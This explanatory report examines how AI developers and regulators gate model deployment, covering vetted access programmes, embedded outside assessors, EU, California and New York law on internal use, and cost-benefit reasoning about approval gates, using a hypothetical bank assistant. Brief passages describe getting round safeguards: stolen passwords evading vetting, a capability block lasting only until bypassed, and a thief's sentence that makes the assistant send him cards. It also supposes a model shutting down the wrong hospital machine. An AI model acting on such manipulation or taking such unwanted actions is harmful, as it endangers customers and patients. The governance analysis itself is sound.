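A developer can open a useful but dangerous model to people it has vetted, an option between keeping it for staff and releasing it to everyone. OpenAI does this through Daybreak, a programme for people who defend computer systems, and Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. Both give approved users abilities that the company withholds from the general public.

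Vetting helps because a dangerous request and a legitimate one may be worded identically. A software company might ask a model to find security flaws in a popular program so that it can repair them, and a criminal might make the same request. No classifier can tell the two apart from the text alone, but a developer that knows who is asking can let the software company through and block the rest. The developer can also hold vetted users to a contract and end their access later, which it couldn't do after publishing the weights.

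Anthropic has both delayed and restricted its model Mythos. Amodei said in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). In June, Anthropic widely released a version blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks (Claims Journal, 2026, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*). Such a block lets most customers have the model sooner, but it also prevents a small firm from using the model to check its own website for flaws, and it protects others only until someone finds a way around it.

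Selected access is still external deployment, and therefore activation. It can affect people other than the vetted users. For example, if a security company uses the model to test a hospital's network and the model shuts down the wrong machine, patients could be harmed.

Outsiders can also get around the approved list by stealing passwords. Suppose a developer approves 100 organisations and each lets 50 employees use the model. If one employee in a thousand has a password stolen, outsiders will have about five ways in. Developers can reduce the risk by requiring a physical security key or by monitoring accounts for sudden changes in use, but they should expect a few failures.

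An uneventful trial with selected users also doesn't show that a public release would be safe, because vetting removes the people most likely to attack. A canary release, by contrast, picks users more or less at random. Vetted users can tell the developer whether the model is helpful and whether it takes unwanted actions by itself. The developer still has to pay skilled people to act like criminals to find out how well the classifiers resist them.

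The vetting also raises a fairness problem. Large companies with security departments will pass it more easily, so their software might be repaired months before a small charity's. That seems acceptable for a short period if most people use the large companies' software, but it becomes harder to defend if the period has no end date.

### How much outside assessors can check

OpenAI and Anthropic each decide whether their own models are ready. Critics say this amounts to the companies grading their own work, and the companies also write the standards. Anthropic lists three versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. It publishes each version with the changes marked so outsiders can see them. Frequent revision may well improve the rules, since the technology changes quickly, but a company can also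 revise a rule because it finds it inconvenient.

OpenAI paused training in August and again in September, and Anthropic gave up six weeks in a close race. These decisions are evidence that a developer can act against its immediate commercial interest. They don't show how often a developer should have stopped and didn't, because the public mostly hears about the stops. A company that lets staff use a model too early is unlikely to announce it if nothing visible goes wrong.

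Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations whose staff will examine the company's safety work from inside. The arrangements include a secure place to work at the company, rules for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest, and a period before the assessors publish.

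OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Several safety researchers think the company has delivered much less, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's Slack messages. Apollo has said it can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts it, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

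That last rule is the most worrying. An employee who thinks a model went to staff too soon may not want her managers to know she said so. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. These options help an assessor who already knows whom to ask, but they do little if the assessor doesn't know there is a problem.

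OpenAI has some good reasons to limit the assessors' access. Slack contains private conversations, customer details and research that competitors would want to see, and each extra account is another that could be stolen. The company also says that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says they have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive models and tools. Access to a monitoring system may be more useful than any number of Slack messages for answering questions such as whether the system catches a certain kind of misbehaviour.

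Narrow access still leaves a lot unchecked. In the bank example, two reviewers who each noticed 80% of serious faults together missed 4%. If the second reviewer is an assessor who can see only half of the relevant material, she catches 40% of the faults the first one missed, and 12% get through. OpenAI could improve on this without giving assessors access to all of Slack. Each time it decides to move a model to staff use, it could let assessors read the discussions about that decision, with personal details removed, and let any employee speak to them in confidence.

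Even with more access, assessors would not have the power to decide whether a model is used. OpenAI says it aims to give people a clearer view of how laboratories handle risks. An assessor who thinks a model is unsafe can therefore object and eventually publish, but the company can still go ahead. Publishing puts some pressure on developers, who care what governments, customers and potential recruits think of them. That pressure is more likely to affect a public release planned for next month than staff use that has already begun. Developers also choose their assessors, who may soften their criticism in the hope of being invited back.

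A November 2026 METR report on Anthropic's use of AI to significantly speed up its model development gives some idea of what publication can achieve. According to NPR, the report made people in the field worry about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful models by itself, and some of them are calling for regulation against the practice. Outsiders would have struggled to learn about the speed-up from released models alone, because it was happening inside the company.

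## At which step does the law require permission?

For most AI systems, the law does not require permission at any step. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States set out what developers must assess, record and publish, and most of these duties begin when a model or product reaches someone outside the company. The rules for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and trading algorithms, however, require separate decisions at several steps.

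Even where a permit exists, it only allows an organisation to activate a system. Somebody still has to decide whether to activate it, just as a hospital decides whether to use a medical device that a regulator has cleared for sale.

### How the EU AI Act defines release

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, follows the pattern of European product-safety law. Duties begin when a product reaches the market or its first user. Three definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, part of its online guide to the Act, fix that moment:

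- *Making available on the market* means supplying the EU market with an AI system or general-purpose model, to distribute or use, as part of a commercial activity. It makes no difference whether anyone pays.
- *Placing on the market* means making it available there for the first time.
- *Putting into service* means supplying an AI system for first use in the EU for its intended purpose, either directly to the organisation that will use it or for the supplier's own use.

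A software company that writes a program to score loan applicants "places it on the market" when it first supplies it to a European bank. Later sales only "make it available". If a bank writes such a program only for its own use, it "puts it into service" when real use begins.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include programs that judge whether people are creditworthy. The hypothetical bank's card assistant would probably not be high-risk. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider does this assessment itself and nobody else has to approve it. Some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical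 features, and some regulated products that contain AI, need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to do these assessments.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of outside assessments for certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must have notified bodies do the assessments, and the provider pays for them. These assessments are the closest the Act comes to requiring permission for a finished product. Each one covers one kind of system for its intended purpose, so an employer that buys the system still has to decide whether to switch it on.

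The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for listed uses such as credit scoring had been due on 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A provider that lawfully releases even one unit before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company that finishes a loan-scoring program in November 2027 therefore has a reason to release it that month instead of testing it until January.

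The law firm Steptoe points out that the amendment does not suspend the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The amendment also bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not release a system intended to make such images, or one that can foreseeably make them and lacks reasonable safeguards. They may still develop the underlying technical capability.

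The Act most clearly requires permission for tests on real people. A provider may run such a test on a high-risk system before release, and a test that meets certain conditions doesn't count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service. It is still an activation, because the system's outputs can affect the people in the test. Under Article 60, a national authority must approve the test plan. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. The people in the test generally have to consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. For most listed uses, the Act requires no official approval for the permanent release that follows.

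### Does the Act cover models that only staff use?

The AI Act does not mention internal deployment. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, tests the arguments on both sides and calls the question open. The best argument that the Act applies has four steps:

1. A company that supplies an AI system for its "own use in the Union" puts it into service, and the Act applies to companies that do this.
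2. Staff rarely use a bare model. They use it inside a system that gives it tools, files and a way to receive instructions.
3. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply when staff in the EU start using one in this way.

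The third step is necessary because the Act's article on scope covers companies that put systems into service, but mentions general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. Pistillo adds that without this step, the Act would cover a company's modest internal tools but not its most powerful models.

The strongest counterargument also comes from Recital 97, which exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model does count as placed on the market if those processes are essential to such a product or service, or affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that summarises staff meetings would probably be exempt, while one that maintains the code of a public chatbot probably would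 not. A model that grades training examples for its successor is harder to classify, because the product that depends on its work does not exist yet.

The Act might also apply to a company with European staff as a "deployer", which in the Act means an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority. It might also cover an American developer whose staff in Europe use the results of a system that runs only in America. All these arguments depend on some connection with Europe, so they probably wouldn't apply to a developer that kept a model and its results inside its Californian offices.

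Pistillo reads the Act's two research exemptions narrowly, so that neither excludes internal deployment altogether. One covers research, testing and development before a system is placed on the market or put into service. It applies to work *on* the system, so it ends when staff start using the system for real tasks. The other covers models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither term.

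Pistillo looks for the missing definitions in EU chemicals law. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up production in a pilot plant as product-oriented. By analogy, a model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour would be exempt, but a system that finds ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would not. Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since the Large Hadron Collider is scientific despite its size, and a discovery about how models work may end up in next year's product.

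Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) also concludes that the Act would cover most internal use of general-purpose models, but it relies on an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis and so does not independently confirm it. The Commission planned to issue more guidance on the Act during 2026. Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations, reports that people had asked the Commission to clarify the research exemptions.

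Even if the Act applies, a developer does not need permission to let its staff use a model. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must assess and reduce that risk. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also promise to keep developing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable, but they define "acceptable" themselves. They must give regulators a detailed report when they place the model on the market. According to Kwon and Casper, when only staff use a model, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

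### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The two are nearly identical, and both define deploying a model as making it available to a third party. Kwon and Casper set out what they require of large developers:

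| Step | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Before developing or operating a frontier model | No registration | Register with the state's financial regulator, and renew every two years |
| Before extensive internal use | Review the assessments of catastrophic risk | The same |
| During internal use | Send the state a confidential summary of the risk assessments every quarter | The same |
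| Before release | Review the assessments and publish a report on the model | The same |
| After a critical safety incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| When staff raise concerns | Provide an anonymous channel; legal protection for staff who work on these risks | No equivalent |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose information, but neither requires an official to approve a release. New York's register lists developers but not the models their staff use. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, so a promise in that framework to hold back a dangerous model has some legal force. But the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version within 30 days.

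Both acts also require a large developer to review its own risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" internally. Neither act defines "extensively", so the developer, which has an obvious interest in the answer, must judge whether the term covers twenty engineers using a model all day.

Quarterly summaries may arrive too late to influence how staff use a model. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. After that wait, staff could use the model to help build its successor for more than two months before it appears in a summary.

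At the federal level, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and forbid them to deploy a system that did not comply, which would be close to requiring a permit. But the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban could not stop the developer's staff from using a system. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was still asking for a law covering internal deployment.

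### What regulators miss before release

Staff may use a model for a long time before the public can. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also cites a METR estimate from early 2026 that developers' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. If legal duties begin only at release, nobody outside the company has a right to know what the model is doing during those months.

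Kwon and Casper argue that the laws borrow from product regulation the assumption that a company first develops a product and then sells it. But an internal model can do real work while its developer is still changing it. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then gives it another tool or trains it on a little more of the company's code every day in February. By March the model may have abilities nobody has assessed, but the company can describe each change as too small to report.

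Regulators also have trouble finding out which models to ask about. Under the federal bill, for example, officials could demand a developer's code and weights, but they would first have to know that the developer had a system the law covered, and they might need that same information to find out. Users, journalists and competitors notice a product's faults once it is on sale, but they can't do this for a model that only staff use unless it does something in public.

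Kwon and Casper compare the texts of laws and bills as they stood in January 2026 and report no case in which one of these gaps led to harm. Several of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed later that year involved models in internal tests or staff use, but outsiders know about most of them only because the companies chose to publish them.

### Three regimes with separate steps

California issues separate permits for each step towards a driverless taxi service. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one for testing on public roads with a trained safety driver, another for testing without a driver, and a third, called a deployment permit, for use by the public. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs authority from the California Public Utilities Commission. Even the first permit allows activation, because the car is on public roads and can hit someone despite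 the safety driver. The company still decides how many cars to send out and whether to run them on a foggy night.

Separate permits let officials withdraw some permissions and leave others in place. In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment but let it continue testing with drivers. A few weeks later, Cruise chose to stop those tests too. One of the DMV's reasons was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, so officials who issue permits still depend on what companies tell them.

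Under the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, senior US Defense Department officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it is issued to the forces for operational use. The directive concerns weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The department's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, with the head of research joining them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

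The first review has to rely on plans, such as how the department will test the weapon and how the design will let commanders exercise judgement over the use of force. At the second, officials can examine test results and training. A later version needs new reviews if its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings differ substantially. Even after both approvals, a commander must decide whether to use the weapon in a particular place, and remains bound by the law of war.

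These reviews are less independent than a DMV permit because the Defense Department approves its own weapons and can rewrite its own directive. The directive exempts some weapons, including certain defensive systems that an operator supervises, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

EU law requires trading algorithms to be approved before use, but the firm itself gives the approval. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm must test an algorithm away from live trading and check that it works with the exchange's system. A person designated by senior management must then authorise its use and any substantial update. Before live trading starts, the firm must limit how many securities the algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up, and the number of exchanges it may use. The firm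 must also be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately.

This is similar to the hypothetical bank's plan for a 1% canary release with an off-switch. The firm has to tell its national regulator that it trades by algorithm, but the regulator does not approve each algorithm.

Rules like these would probably have partly protected Knight Capital in 2012. They would have required someone to authorise the new code, but that decision would not have covered the old code on the eighth server, which nobody intended to run. A working limit on the number of orders or the position size could have stopped the old code long before it made 4 million trades.

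### The case against requiring permission earlier

One difficulty with requiring permission before staff use is deciding where research ends. A researcher who asks a new model to tidy up her code is both testing the model and getting some work done. Requiring a permit for that would burden ordinary research, but Kwon and Casper warn that exempting everything a company calls a test would create a loophole.

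Permits also suit systems that change slowly. Officials might take weeks to approve an internal model that its developer changes every day, and by then the version they approved would be old. If they approved later versions in advance, nobody outside the company would have checked those versions.

Requiring permission early could also delay useful evidence. OpenAI, for example, found failures in its long-running model only once some staff were using it. This objection is weaker against a law that allows small, monitored trials, as California does for self-driving cars with safety drivers.

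Regulators would need detailed information about models that competitors and foreign governments would like to steal. They would also need staff who could understand that information. Otherwise, officials might approve whatever a company sent them, and the company could then use the approval to deflect criticism. Kwon and Casper reply that other industries have dealt with similar problems. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before they test a drug on people.

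A law could also require permission once staff rely on a model for important work or let it reach sensitive systems, whatever the company calls that use. This would follow the risk fairly closely, but officials would have to trust the company's description of how it uses the model. Or the law could require permission once a company had used a certain amount of computing power to run the model. That would be easier to check, but it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

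The objections to requiring a permit for every internal model are strong, but the objections to a duty to give notice are weaker. A developer could notify a regulator on the day its staff first use its most capable model for real work, stating what the model can access, who approved its use and who can stop it. The notice would take a few pages and would not delay the work. Officials would then know that the model existed and whom to ask about it, though the notice would not prevent a bad decision.

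The regimes now in place, together with New York's from January 2027, differ in when a duty begins and in who makes the decision:

| Regime | What triggers the duty | What the law requires | What this covers | Who still decides on activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Placing on the market or putting into service | The provider's own assessment for most listed uses; an outside assessment for some systems | One kind of system, for its intended purpose | The provider, then each organisation that uses the system |
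| EU AI Act: tests of high-risk systems on real people | The start of the test | Official approval, which may be silent | The test plan | The provider |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Placing on the market, which may include some staff use | Documents; for the riskiest models, risk assessment and reports | The model | The developer |
| California's SB 53 | Release to a third party; extensive internal use | Internal review and disclosure | The developer's frontier models | The developer |
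| New York's RAISE Act | The same, and developing or operating a frontier model in the state | Registration, internal review and disclosure | The developer's frontier models | The developer |
| California's driverless car rules | Each kind of testing or public use; carrying passengers | A permit for each | That kind of testing or service | The company |
| Directive 3000.09 | Formal development; fielding | Approval by senior officials each time | The weapon as they reviewed it | The commander |
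| EU trading rules | Live use or a substantial update | Authorisation inside the firm | The algorithm, within limits set beforehand | The person whom senior management designates |

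## When are separate gates worth their cost?

The law rarely requires separate gates, so most organisations have to decide for themselves which to use. Every gate takes time, and while an organisation waits, people go without something that might have helped them.

### What a gate costs

Suppose the bank builds a fraud check that would prevent $20,000 of theft a day. If the check spends ten days in a queue for approval, customers lose $200,000. They don't know the check exists, so they don't complain to the committee, which can easily overlook this cost. The committee can also overestimate the cost of delay, since most ideas that web companies test don't help users.

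Waiting can also make releases riskier. Suppose the bank's engineers finish one change each working day, and each change has a 1% chance of containing a fault. If they release every change when it is ready, they know where to look when something breaks. If they have to wait for a board that meets once a month, 20 changes go out together, and the chance that a release contains at least one fault is 18%. The expected number of faults over the month is the same, but when something breaks, the engineers have 20 changes to check. If they roll back the release, customers also lose the good changes.

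A board may also know less than the people who built the change. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, a guide for software teams, warns that people far from the work may miss a change's implications.

Change advisory boards also rarely reject changes. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that boards at financial firms approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed in 2019, and some rejected nothing all year. The FCA suspected that many boards were coordinating changes more than checking them.

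### What DORA found about outside approval

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a research programme at Google Cloud that surveys people who build and run software. For *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people and sorted them into four groups by how often they released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of their changes failed.

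Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group if an outside body, such as a board or a senior manager, had to approve significant changes at their organisation. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process, whatever it was, were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group.

DORA found no evidence that formal approval lowered the share of changes that failed. Its data supported the idea that more approvals lead to slower, larger releases, which fail more often. One sentence in DORA's report seems to contradict this. It says earlier research found that heavy approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean fewer failures. This is probably a mistake, because the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which used DORA's surveys from 2014 to 2017, reported no correlation, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.

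The 2.6 figure partly reflects how DORA defines its groups. Two of its four measures are about speed, so a team that waits for a board is more likely to fall into the lowest group even if the board catches faults. But changes also failed much more often in the lowest group, typically 46–60% of the time, compared with 0–15% in each of the other groups.

The failure rate also doesn't measure severity. DORA counted any change that degraded a service and needed a repair, so a change that slowed a page counted as much as one that made a bank send cards to thieves. A board that prevented one disaster a year would barely affect the rate.

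DORA's evidence has other limits. Its survey mostly reached teams that already knew about the methods it favoured, because it recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. Respondents reported their own performance. The link between approval and performance was significant at the 5% level, while most links in DORA's model passed a much stricter test. Jez Humble, a co-author, had argued for frequent releases for years.

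DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed 4,867 people and found that those who relied more on AI reported releasing changes faster but also having more failed releases and unplanned repairs. It found no evidence that AI use reduced the damage these failures did, so it did not support some engineers' argument that the exchange is fair because a fast team can also fix its mistakes quickly.

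DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) adds that testing and approval must handle much more code, or it will pile up waiting for manual review. The report doesn't retest whether boards prevent failures.

### Why the surveys don't settle the question

The FCA examined more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes, which firms generally scrutinise more. The firms said the rate was higher because major changes are complicated and hard to break into smaller parts. That is a better explanation of the correlation than the idea that scrutiny causes incidents.

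DORA's result could have a similar explanation. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees did worse in its survey, and DORA thinks this is probably because they have heavy approval processes and systems that depend closely on one another. If the systems cause most of the failures, approval boards will look harmful just because the same companies have them. Organisations may also create boards in response to failures. DORA says they often add approvals after something goes wrong, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first.

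The same caution applies to evidence in favour of formal control. The FCA found fewer incidents at firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old. The arrangements may have worked, or firms with few incidents may have had no reason to change them.

DORA's finding still deserves some weight, because others have found something similar. Forrester's *The New Change Management*, based on the research company's own survey, reports that sending every change to a board did not correlate with failure rates or service availability, although effective change management in general correlated strongly with availability. The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases did better, as DORA's research would predict.

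This is good evidence against sending every change to a board, but much weaker evidence about whether to send only the riskiest 1%. It also doesn't count against shadow operation, which produces new evidence. A board that meets without new evidence can only discuss what the builders already know.

### What separate gates can prevent

A gate is most valuable before a harm that rollback can't undo, such as giving a thief a customer's address.

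Some faults also appear only under live conditions. DORA notes in its 2019 report that failures often arise from interactions between parts of a system that each seem to be working normally, and that test environments may not reproduce these interactions. The bank could find such a fault through shadow operation or a canary release, but probably not by adding another reviewer.

Launch pressure is a reason to have a separate person make the decision. One engineer told DORA in a 2025 interview that AI had raised expectations and that leaders had set "a pretty hard deadline" for shipping a product. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster and that "stability kind of comes second".

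Neither the figures from DORA, the FCA and Forrester nor the failures at Knight Capital, Google and xAI can show how many serious faults staged rollout prevents, which would be useful to know.

A company could measure the effect of shadow operation by choosing at random which changes go through it. If 2% of changes had a serious fault and shadow operation caught 60% of those faults, the company would need about 3,000 changes to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The FCA's firms averaged 35,000 changes a year, but few of those could have caused a disaster. A smaller company could instead record which serious faults its shadow runs catch and which they miss, although it might take years to record ten.

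### How long the bank should wait

Suppose there is a 2% chance that card reissue has a hidden fault that would cost 10,000 customers $500 each, or $5 million in total. A shadow run would catch 60% of such faults. On average, it saves:

0.02 × 0.60 × $5,000,000 = $60,000

While the bank waits, it pays staff $10,000 a day to do work that the assistant could do. A three-day shadow run is worth its $30,000 cost. A ten-day run isn't worth $100,000, because even if the extra week let the bank catch every such fault, the run would only break even.

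The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them:

| Assumption | Average saving from shadow operation | Longest delay worth paying for |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $60,000 | 6 days |
| The chance of a fault is 0.5% | $15,000 | 1.5 days |
| The chance of a fault is 10% | $300,000 | 30 days |
| Shadow operation catches 20% of such faults | $20,000 | 2 days |
| The bank can repair all but $200,000 of the damage | $2,400 | 6 hours |
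| A 1% canary would limit three quarters of such faults to 100 customers | $15,450 | 1.5 days |
| Customers also lose $10,000 a day by waiting | $60,000 | 3 days |
| The bank counts only the $1 million of damage that it would pay for itself | $12,000 | 1.2 days |

The chance of a fault is the hardest number to estimate. If one of the bank's last 50 comparable launches had a fault this serious, 2% is a natural guess, but with so few launches the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 11%. Depending on the rate, the justified delay would be anywhere from four hours to a month. People can therefore choose a low number because they want to launch, or a high one because they fear blame, without contradicting the record. The bank should ask for the estimate before anyone proposes a launch date, preferably from someone who gains nothing either way.

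The canary row matters because gates overlap. If a canary would reveal a fault after it had harmed only a few people, an earlier shadow run would prevent less harm. The bank should therefore work out what each gate adds to the others. In this case, a day and a half is still enough to collect 10,000 shadow requests and check the disagreements.

In the last row, customers would bear four fifths of the damage. A bank that counts only its own losses will then stop the shadow run after about a day, although six days would be worthwhile for the bank and its customers together. The bank can correct for this by counting customers' losses in full, but it must then also count what they lose by waiting.

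An average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A million customers might each save a few minutes while one loses her savings, and their convenience doesn't compensate her. For harms like this, the committee should limit how much any one person may be harmed, and use the calculation only to choose among options within that limit.

### Which changes can share one decision

The same reasoning gives a rule for matching gates to changes. The expected loss is roughly:

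chance of a fault × people affected before someone stops it × harm to each that remains after repair

Novelty makes a fault more likely and its probability harder to estimate. Reach determines how many people a fault affects. The harm to each person depends on what the system has the power to do and whether the bank can reverse the fault's effects.

Because these factors multiply, a change can reach everyone and still need very little review. Suppose a new greeting has a 5% chance of being confusing, and 30,000 customers would see it before anyone fixed it. If the confusion wastes one cent's worth of each customer's time, the expected loss is $15, which is less than a meeting about it would cost.

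The bank could apply the rule like this:

1. If rollback would undo nearly all the harm, one person other than the author can approve the change and activate it. If the change reaches many people, the bank should add a canary.
2. If some harm would remain but the change is familiar or affects few people, the bank can rely on earlier research approval and repeat only the tests that the change might affect. Somebody outside the team then decides on activation.
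3. If serious harm would remain, and the change is either new or able to affect many people without a human check, it needs every gate and an independent activation authority.

| Change | Reversibility | Reach | Novelty | Power to act | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording for the fixed greeting | Full | Every customer | Low | None | One colleague approves and activates |
| The assistant suggests a card to cancel, and staff decide | High, if staff really check | One department | Moderate | Suggestions only | Local validation, then the head of the department activates |
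| Reissue of one more type of card | Low | Customers with that card | Low | Cancels and orders cards | Local validation and a short shadow run, then someone the committee has named activates |
| First use of card reissue | Low | Up to a million requests a month | High | Cancels and orders cards | Every gate, with activation by the risk committee |
| Publication of a model's weights | None | Anyone | High | Whatever its users connect it to | Every gate, because there is no later chance to stop |

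People should judge a change by what it lets the system do. Even a single line of code belongs in the last group of the numbered rule if it gives the assistant permission to change addresses. Teams may also split a risky change into ten small ones that each qualify for light review, so somebody should occasionally check what the assistant can do now that it couldn't six months ago.

### When waiting is also dangerous

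Suppose a thief finds a sentence that gets the assistant to send him cards, and he shares it with others. The bank is now losing $10,000 an hour. An engineer has written a fix, but each hour spent testing it costs the bank as much as a day of testing did before.

The best response is usually to switch off card reissue, and nobody has to approve that step. Staff take over, the thefts through the assistant stop, and the cost of waiting returns to $10,000 a day. The fix can then go through the usual tests.

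Sometimes a system can't be switched off safely, perhaps because the staff who used to do the work have left, or because the broken part is itself a filter that blocks stolen card numbers. Suppose the fix has a 5% chance of causing $500,000 of new damage. Replaying recent requests for an hour catches half of such mistakes, so it saves $12,500 on average and costs $10,000. A full day of shadow operation might catch 80% and save $20,000, but it would cost $240,000. The engineer should do the replay, get a second person to read the fix, and release it. Skipping the replay would be a mistake. At Knight Capital, a hurried fix spread a fault to seven healthy servers.

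Emergency changes don't seem especially dangerous. At the firms the FCA reviewed, 1.5% of more than 33,000 emergency changes caused a new incident, a slightly lower rate than for other changes. The FCA suggests that staff may be more careful in an emergency, but that some new faults may be missing from the figures because an incident was already open.

The greater danger is that people will label ordinary changes as emergencies to avoid slow approval. Emergency changes made up 3–5% of the total, but almost 20% at some firms. The FCA connects the higher rate with old systems that break more often, though people might also be avoiding a three-week queue. DORA recommends making the ordinary process fast enough to use in emergencies. If a fix skips a gate, the bank can make its approval expire after two days, so that someone must finish the missing tests or remove the fix by then.

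### Automated gates

A program can apply many checks without making anyone wait for a meeting. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change while engineers are still working on it, and that automated tests and monitoring catch what the colleague misses. Peer review also keeps duties separate. A program can then enforce limits that no reviewer may waive, such as DORA's example of blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a threshold.

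Whether separate gates are worth their cost matters more as AI writes more code. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), Spotify's engineers now merge more than twice as many changes a month as before, and the company has revised its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollbacks. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes what happens when checking doesn't keep up. The newsletter, which is linked to CircleCI, a seller of automated testing, reports that activity on unfinished features has grown by 40% since early 2026, but that most teams aren't releasing work any faster. Even peer review can become a bottleneck, and *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026) urges engineering leaders to move beyond such bottlenecks.

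An automated gate still needs a named person to choose its rule. The bank's committee could decide once that engineers may reword the assistant's instructions if a replay of 10,000 requests produces no new wrong cancellations, the assistant gains no new permissions, and a 1% canary stays within its limits for a week. A program would check each change and send the committee only the ones that failed.

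The committee has then made the activation decision for a whole class of changes. This takes much less work than 50 meetings, but it works only if the conditions cover the harms that matter. The bank should also draw new requests for each replay, so that engineers can't tune the instructions to the old ones. Someone should also examine a few of the changes that passed.
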